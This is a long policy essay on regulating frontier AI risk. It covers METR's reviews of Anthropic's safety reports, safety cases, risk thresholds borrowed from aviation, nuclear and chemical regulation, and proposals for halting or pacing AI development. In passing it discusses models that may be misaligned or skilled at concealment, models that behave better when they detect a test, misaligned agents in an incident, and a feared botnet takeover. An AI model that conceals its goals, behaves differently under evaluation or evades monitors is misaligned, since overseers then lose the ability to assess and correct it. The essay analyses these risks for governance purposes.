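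They could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling this out with confidence. They also were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models lack the ability, rather than because of safeguards the next model might inherit, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. That ability is also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not reliably carry out several weeks of frontier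 research by itself, partly because it misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended task.

The review was "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not check the company's data or question the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

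METR had made similar criticisms before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the evidence that the model behaved well. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Such a claim could still be correct, so a regulator that requires risk estimates would have to decide whether to reject one that is plausible but poorly supported.

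More access to private data doesn't always remove uncertainty. METR had far more private data for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but much of it still had several plausible interpretations.

Comparing companies might help more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. If developers counted incidents in the same way and pooled the results, assessors could begin to estimate a base rate, at least for minor failures.

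### Safety cases

Anthropic's eight claims come close to a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind prepares before a release. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and railways, aircraft makers and hospitals have since adopted them. The method suits frontier AI because it doesn't need a failure rate for every part. The developer states a main claim, such as "this model will not help a novice build a biological weapon", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can challenge the weakest claim.

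A conclusion that depends on several claims can be much less certain than any one of them. If it requires five independent claims and the reviewer is 90 per cent sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 59 per cent sure that all five are true. Anthropic's claims are not independent, which makes them harder to combine. If its models were good at concealment, the company's evidence would be weaker both on how they behave and on how well its monitoring works.

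Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which is that AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished model just before release. In other industries, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. For a frontier model, such decisions would include some made before training, such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the data.

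Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision the company has already made. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

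The danger that a model is safe only on paper is greatest when its developer writes the safety argument, chooses the evidence and approves the result. A regulator could require each safety case to list the findings that would prove it wrong, and ask reviewers to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous. The regulator would also have to set the acceptable level of risk before the assessment starts, because otherwise the developer could calculate the risk and then decide that it is low enough.

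## How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide?

Regulators in other dangerous industries have set limits on risk for decades. Although their numbers don't transfer directly to frontier AI, their methods are useful because setting those limits meant deciding which harms to count, how to treat very large accidents and how much to spend on preventing them.

### Aircraft, reactors and chemical plants

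American law requires a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), translates phrases like this into numerical limits. Each limit applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
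| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours from such faults. Adding up the risk from every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 types of catastrophic failure and allowed each type a hundredth of the limit, or one per billion flight-hours.

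The limit therefore came from an accident rate and two rough guesses. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't let manufacturers use a calculation to dismiss a failure that experience shows can happen.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals relative to the other risks people face. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, and the same percentage applies to cancer deaths. Kadak (2008), in lecture notes for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, converts these goals to about 1 in 2 million a year for an early death and 1 in 500,000 for a fatal cancer.

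Engineers can't easily design a pump to meet a limit on cancer deaths, so the NRC also uses a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. A hundred reactors exactly at that limit would average one damaged core a century. Core damage endangers the public mainly if radioactive material then escapes, and the commission proposed studying a separate guideline of a 1 in a million chance per year of a large release (NRC, 1998). To meet both figures exactly, a plant's containment would have to prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core-damage accidents.

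The safety goals are not binding regulations. The NRC told its staff to use them when writing general requirements, not when deciding whether to license a particular plant.

Britain combines limits with a duty to keep improving. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives these guidelines for a person's yearly risk of death:

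- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million, if the company has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million. Regulators don't usually demand more, though the company must still take any reasonable precautions.

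Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for chemical sites, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit. On those figures, a company whose risk is close to the unacceptable band might have to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one expected death.

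In practice, the duty to reduce risk matters more than the upper limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, British construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

### Why larger accidents get stricter limits

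A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between a factory that kills one neighbour a year and a factory that kills 50 in an explosion every 50 years. Regulators capture the difference with a frequency-severity curve, or F-N curve, which shows how often accidents that kill at least *N* people are likely to happen. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, and a site passes if its whole curve stays below the line.

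HSE's limit is based on a single judgment that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

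To apply the limit to accidents with other death tolls, someone has to choose how quickly the allowed probability falls as deaths increase. The withdrawn HSE guidance assumed that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch nuclear limit requires it to be a hundred times rarer. Koessler and colleagues give that limit as a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/*N*² for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people. The table applies both rules.

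| Deaths in one accident | British line | Dutch nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 billion |

The British line limits expected deaths (deaths multiplied by probability) to 0.01 a year for every size of accident. The Dutch rule sets a lower limit for larger accidents, so it treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents.

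Rasbash studied statistics on fatal fires and found some evidence that societies are more averse to large accidents than their death tolls alone would explain. A large disaster can also overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. But spending more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one may save fewer people overall. The withdrawn HSE guidance noted that research had questioned this kind of weighting and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

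The case for extra strictness is stronger for frontier AI, because the worst accidents might leave too few survivors for humanity to recover. A limit on individual risk would be dangerously lax. If a model had a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be on the edge of Britain's "broadly acceptable" band, but with 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. Extending the British line to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year.

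Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and HSE warns that its criterion may not suit risks, such as a burst dam, that are very different from those of industrial sites. But the calculation shows that the two kinds of limit can differ by a factor of about 800,000, so a standard of "one in a million" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of limit applies.

### Should AI have risk thresholds?

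California's SB 53 specifies the severity in a risk threshold but not the likelihood. Its figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is close to the one in HSE's criterion.

Company frameworks are not much clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework that uses Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" at 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" were vague. The paper recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

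Koessler and colleagues think risk limits do more than keep companies from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. If the same limit on expected deaths covers biology and hacking, a company can direct its safety budget to the larger danger. A risk limit also lets developers find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be outdated.

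The main argument Koessler and colleagues give against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

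Others object that the maker of a general-purpose model, like an electricity supplier, can't foresee or take responsibility for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues answer that a regulator can specify which harms count. They think limits on developers are most justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company built the product that caused it. Such a limit could leave out job losses caused by AI but would count the victims of an attack planned with a model.

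They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, much as the NRC uses its safety goals to write general requirements. The regulator first chooses an acceptable level of risk, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and works out how capable an AI model can be before the risk exceeds that level.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to add no more than one successful biological attack per 1,000 years, and expects ten attempts a year. The model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points, for example from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent. If safeguards keep three-quarters of attackers from getting the model's help, the limit for the rest rises to 0.04 points.

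No practical trial could measure such a small difference directly, so testers would have to measure performance on easier steps and use the results to estimate the effect on a whole attack. The answer also depends on the number of attempts. If there were 100 a year, the model could add only a tenth as much. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, alongside expert judgement and other evidence, but not determine them.

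Developers could also use the risk threshold directly as a second check. A model that passed its capability tests but exceeded the threshold might need approval from the board or regulator, or further testing.

The regulator also has to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. If 20 models are each allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk could reach about 1 in 500 a year. The officials who certified Concorde dealt with a similar problem by setting a total first and then dividing it. Dividing a total of 1 in 10,000 a year equally among the 20 models would allow each one 1 in 200,000.

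### One estimate, two verdicts

Even with a clear limit, an uncertain estimate can pass or fail depending on which figure the regulator uses. Suppose the limit on a model's added risk of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and an assessor considers three possibilities:

| Possible added risk per year | Probability that this is the true figure |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 60% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% |
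| 1 in 2,000 | 10% |

The median, or middle estimate, is 1 in a million, so the model passes by a factor of 100. The mean, which weights each possibility by its probability, is about 1 in 19,000, so the model still passes. But the 95th percentile, which the assessor is 95 per cent sure the risk does not exceed, is 1 in 2,000, five times too high to pass.

A high percentile isn't always stricter than the mean. Suppose the assessor is 96 per cent sure that the risk is 1 in 100,000 but sees a 4 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. The 95th percentile is then 1 in 100,000 and passes easily. The mean is about 1 in 2,400 and fails, because it includes the 4 per cent chance of a much higher risk, which the 95th percentile leaves out.

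Aviation can use averages because its estimates are fairly precise. The FAA may accept a calculation for a catastrophic failure that is within about a factor of three of the limit, whereas estimates of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. In some other fields, a "one in a million" figure is an upper bound, and the true risk is probably much lower, according to teaching material from the Open University.

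For catastrophic harm, a regulator could require a model to pass on both the mean and a high percentile of its estimated risk. The first test would cover unlikely but very large risks, and the second would provide a margin for error. A developer that failed only the second test could gather evidence to rule out the worst possibilities, without changing the model.

### Four principles for setting the limit

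Regulators often copy limits from other industries, but these limits vary so widely that regulators need a principle for choosing among them. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

**A fixed ceiling** gives everyone the same minimum protection, however much others would gain from the risk. HSE says such limits can in practice lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on preventing them. A ceiling could also block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered. The reply is that a government can consider these benefits when it sets the ceiling, and doesn't have to reconsider it each time a company wants to release a profitable model.

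**Weighing costs against benefits** avoids wasting a useful technology. Suppose a model produces benefits worth $100 billion a year but adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Even if the regulator values each life at $10 million, the benefits are ten times the cost. Many people would still refuse the risk, especially those who got none of the benefits. Cost-benefit analysis by itself sets no limit above which a risk is always unacceptable.

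Its defenders can reply that refusing also has victims, such as patients who would have lived if the model had helped find a cure. This argument is strong if the estimates of benefit are good, but they may be as uncertain as the estimates of harm. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used aviation data to decide how much benefit, measured by company revenue, would justify one death. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

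A standard of **no increase over the baseline** appeals to people who never agreed to any new risk. Taken literally, it would forbid almost any powerful tool, since criminals can use most of them. For loss of control, a risk that barely existed before capable AI, it would amount to a ban. A more workable version also counts the ways a model reduces risk. For example, a model that helps attackers find software flaws may help defenders fix even more of them.

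The baseline also has to exclude rivals' expected behaviour. Otherwise, Koessler and colleagues warn, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

**Precaution** means requiring more safety when harm would be irreversible and the evidence is poor. When the uncertainty is large, HSE sometimes gives more weight to an accident's consequences than to its likelihood. Critics object that people can imagine almost any invention causing a disaster, and that delay has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma".

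The best argument for precaution is that society can usually recover from a delay but may not recover from a global catastrophe. But precaution needs a minimum standard of evidence, such as a plausible route to harm that independent experts can't rule out. Precaution is also easier to justify when people have an alternative. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was very hard to control, and it kept the ban partly because industry could use other substances. Similarly, an older, weaker AI model may be an adequate substitute for a dangerous new one in some uses.

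Companies often promise the best available safeguards. That promise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because the best available safeguards may be excessive for a harmless model and inadequate for a very dangerous one. HSE illustrates the problem of excess with a furniture factory that has to be as clean as a medicines factory.

Governments can use more than one principle. Britain's three bands combine a ceiling on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits below it. A sensible version for frontier AI would have a strict ceiling on the risk of irreversible catastrophes, with a large margin for uncertainty, and a duty to reduce smaller risks as far as reasonably practicable.

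The limit could also be stricter before release than afterwards. HSE is more willing to advise against new homes near chemical plants than to demand expensive changes where homes already exist, because refusing permission for unbuilt homes is relatively cheap. Likewise, withholding a new model causes less disruption than withdrawing it once hospitals and businesses depend on it.

### Who should choose?

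Developers know their models best, but they are poorly suited to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they receive the revenue from a release while the public bears most of the harm if it goes wrong. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, but still encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, since every decision to release a model already accepts some risk.

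Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are separate tasks. Virologists can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths would be acceptable in exchange for faster drug discovery. A legislature could decide that and set an overall limit on risk. A regulator could then turn the limit into capability thresholds and update them as models and tests change. In the Canvey Island decision, specialists similarly estimated the risk, and ministers answered to Parliament for accepting it.

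Elected politicians may react more strongly to a recent disaster than the expected number of deaths justifies. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The British government proposed licensing companies that ran such activities, even though past deaths were rare and it normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous work. A public consultation supported the plan, and the rules took effect in 1996. People expected a very high standard of care from companies responsible for children, and a democracy can reasonably act on that preference, even if the rules look excessive on a simple count of expected deaths.

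The risks people accept in daily life are a poor substitute for asking them what risk they would accept. Drivers accept a fairly high risk of death, but they choose to drive and benefit from the journey, whereas nobody chooses to be exposed to an engineered pandemic. HSE recognises a similar difference by setting a risk limit for the public ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

Meaningful consultation also requires information. In its report on the tolerability of nuclear risks, HSE argued that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how companies control them. People can't give informed consent to the risk from a frontier model if its developer has redacted the most useful evidence.

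The hardest question is how to include people abroad. American nuclear regulators can focus on people who live near a plant, using distances of 1 and 50 miles, according to Koessler and colleagues. But harm from a frontier model could happen anywhere. A farmer in Ghana who had no vote on the risk limit and no share of the profit could die in a pandemic that began with an American model.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they intended to jointly identify thresholds for severe AI risks. Nearly two years later, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that global risk frameworks were "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". An international body could give countries without frontier AI developers a vote on the limit, but the countries that do have them would have to agree to be bound by it. Until then,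 a national regulator could at least count a death abroad the same as a death at home, and publish its proposed limit so that foreign governments can challenge it before it takes effect.

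## What should trigger a halt in development, and what should end it?

Once a government has set a limit on acceptable risk, it has to decide what a developer must do when a model exceeds it. In the most serious cases, the developer would have to stop. A halting rule has to specify which activities must stop, what triggers the halt, who orders it, how long it lasts and what evidence is needed to end it.

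The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop quickly. The letter had no trigger except the date, and it gave no way to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4. It asked developers to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, but included no test of whether the protocols were good enough for training to resume. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading developer stopped training in response.

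### Stopping one activity leaves others running

A developer can stop releasing a model, using it inside the company, using it for AI research, or training more capable ones. Each kind of halt deals with a different danger.

| What stops | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Misuse by customers | Thieves steal the weights, or the model does damage inside the company |
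| Internal use | Sabotage or escape by agents working in the company | Thieves steal the weights, or further training produces a more dangerous model |
| Use for AI research | The newest model speeding up work on its successor | Customers misuse the model, and research continues with older ones |
| Training of more capable models | New dangerous abilities | Anything that existing models can already do |

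To be complete, a ban on training has to cover post-training as well as pretraining, because a developer that stopped only its pretraining runs could still make large gains. OpenAI's o3, for example, was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss.

The rule also has to specify whether a halt covers small experiments. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a voluntary pause in which a company stops either its frontier training runs alone or its small-scale capability research too. He thinks a company can define its own pause fairly easily by referring to its existing teams and projects. A regulator's definition is harder to write because it has to fit several companies that organise their work differently and have a reason to relabel it.

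### Four possible triggers

OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development when a model's dangerous capabilities reach the Critical level. Testers can look for such capabilities before they cause harm, but the model already exists by the time testers find them.

Another trigger is a gap between capability and safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that once a model passes a set level of capability, the law should stop its developer from training or deploying it "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This would give companies a reason to invest in safeguards, because a company whose safeguards kept up with its models' capabilities would not have to stop under this rule.

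This trigger's weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that they would usually give in, and that companies would carry on as before with the assessors' approval.

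A serious incident is harder to dispute. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as its two reasons for slowing development in August 2026. But an incident comes late, and the damage it does depends partly on luck. The break-in hurt nobody and cost little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

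A rule that counted only deaths and financial losses would therefore have missed the most informative incident of the year. A better rule would also consider what the model tried to do and which controls failed. Even then, incidents can't be the only trigger for a halt, because people may not be able to recover from the worst ones.

The last candidate is AI that automates its own development. The worry is that research will move faster than the tests, safeguards and laws meant to control it, even if the model isn't dangerous in itself. This trigger needs a measure of how much of the research people still direct. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to report the share of their computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of the results that a human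 examines. Reports would be due every quarter, and within four business days of any major change.

A regulator could set a minimum share of research agents' output that a company's staff must check, and halt the automated work when the company falls below it. If staff check 20 per cent of the output, and the output grows tenfold while they check the same amount, the share falls to 2 per cent. Companies could meet the minimum with hurried checks, so ARI would also ask whether supervisors have enough time and information to assess what they see.

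### How early the trigger has to be

Safeguards take time to build, so a trigger at the dangerous level itself is too late. Suppose that a model's hacking ability, measured by the length of the attacks it can carry out by itself, doubles every four months. Testing takes six weeks, and building and checking new safeguards takes another five months, about six and a half months in all. In that time the ability grows by a factor of 2^(6.5/4), or about 3.1. The trigger therefore has to sit near one third of the dangerous level:

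trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−time needed / doubling time)

If a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out an attack that would take a skilled hacker 300 hours, work on the safeguards has to start when it can carry out one that would take about 97 hours. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
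| Original example | 32% |
| Ability doubles every three months | 22% |
| Ability doubles every two months | 11% |
| Testers examine the model only once every two months | 23% |
| Tests reveal only two-thirds of the model's real ability | 22% |

The fourth row is lower because a model could pass the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed for two months. The second and third rows show why automated research matters so much to a halting rule. If a regulator set the trigger at 32 per cent and AI then sped up research so that ability doubled every two months, the developer would have three and a quarter months to do work that takes six and a half.

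After this early trigger, the developer could continue development while it built the safeguards, and halt only if they weren't ready by a second, higher threshold. METR has published a template safety framework for developers that are not yet at the frontier. It includes "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazard thresholds, an early warning protocol and a section on halting.

The calculation assumes that ability grows smoothly, but developers train models in generations. If each generation were four times as capable as the last, a model just below the trigger of 32 per cent of the dangerous level could be followed by one at almost 128 per cent. A regulator would need a forecast of the new model's ability before each large training run, and a lower trigger if the forecast was uncertain.

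Westover compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver shouldn't do this even if they know exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

### Who orders the halt, and who has to prove what

ARI's blueprint has the most detailed procedure for halting development. It would apply to companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Senior officials in offices named by the law could order such a company to stop developing a model, using it internally or releasing it. They could also order specific safeguards or recall a model already in use.

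A halt order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

That is a sensible safeguard against the kind of unexplained intervention Anthropic faced in June 2026. But it works much better for a model that has been caught breaking into hospitals than for one that might be able to. Evidence about hidden misalignment is often too weak to show that harm is imminent, and in those cases a judge who applied the test strictly would have to let training resume.

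ARI expects officials to use the emergency power rarely, because developers would also have to write stopping conditions into their own safety frameworks, which would have to meet federal minimum standards. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute.

So the blueprint handles doubt in opposite ways, depending on the type of halt. If three months of tests neither confirm nor rule out a danger, an emergency order would probably lapse because the government has to prove the danger, while a halt under the developer's framework would continue because the dispute is still open. For catastrophic harm, there is a good argument for making the developer prove its case, since it has the data and can run more tests. But a weak or mistaken objection could then stop a company for a long time, so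 the framework would need a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and training, through a "well-defined administrative process" that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports giving it this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers a government's flawed judgement to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

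### What evidence should end it

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: holding back AI development, measuring its risks, and making a new level of capability safe. A halt uses the first. It makes sense to end the halt when one of the other two has improved enough that the safeguards are adequate or better tests show the danger was smaller than people feared, rather than on a fixed date, which could arrive before either has happened.

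The evidence required to end a halt should also depend on what triggered it. If the trigger was a dangerous capability, the halt should last until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the new safeguards. After an incident, the company should explain the cause, fix it, and rerun the same situation, although a model may behave better in the rerun because it detects a test. If the company had automated too much of its research, it should have to show that people can again follow and correct the work.

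Regulators should agree on the conditions for ending a halt before it begins. OpenAI was still working out what counted as adequate safeguards for a Critical model while it prepared to release one, which is when a company has the most reason to accept weaker ones. Work can also restart in stages, as it did at Fort Detrick. An AI regulator could first allow safety research on a halted model, then limited internal use, and finally release.

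### From pausing to pacing

Leaders of the AI companies used to dismiss stopping. In a 2023 OpenAI post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, and thought that stopping would take something like a global surveillance regime. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because nobody knew how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

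In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow development, but did not specify when it should be used.

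Pacing means choosing how fast AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the methods into speed limits, which cap the rate of progress; safety gates, which a developer must pass before going further; and input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power. He thinks lasting control would need all of them in sequence. He also warns that if nobody prepares a workable method, frightened politicians will use a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two companies.

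#### Amodei's waiting period

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek worldwide coordination. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

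*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities.

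Under the speed limit, the newest of these ideas, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is dangerous, though somebody has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

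*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model. It is still short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

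Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. His figures and Gould and Bostock's come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

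Amodei hopes pacing will provide "even an extra year or two". In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Each day of a 14-day wait adds more, about 2.6 days, which suggests that the benefit per day shrinks as the wait gets longer. The wait needed for a one-year delay may therefore be longer than this estimate.

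#### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should increase people's power to act and leave them in control. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

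They suggest perplexity as the common measure, but the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a good trigger because it compares the model with its overseers. Suppose monitors catch 99 per cent of one model's attempts to break rules in tests, but only 90 per cent of its successor's. A threshold of 95 per cent would halt the successor's development even if it scored no better on any test of general ability.

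Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, a striking change from 2023. But their proposal isn't yet a halting rule because, as Constantin points out, they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

#### The AI Futures options

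The AI Futures Project has more specific proposals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options for the American government, starting with the simplest:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
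2. Minimum shares of computing power for other uses, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would publish the code and results of the safety research, with few exceptions, so that they couldn't easily disguise other work as safety.
3. A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
4. A maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors.

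They recommend the second or third option. The shares in the second would leave a company only 5 per cent of its computing power for everything else, including training better models. The fourth is their ideal, but they think it needs more preparation and would work badly under an incompetent or malicious government. Their example of a limit is an existential risk of less than 1 per cent a month. A risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent a year, far more than any regulator accepts from a reactor or a chemical plant, so the example is better read as illustrating the method than as setting a tolerable level of danger.

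In November, Larsen and Dean developed the second option in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A cap would then limit the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power this way, so a 15 per cent cap would force it to cut this work by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

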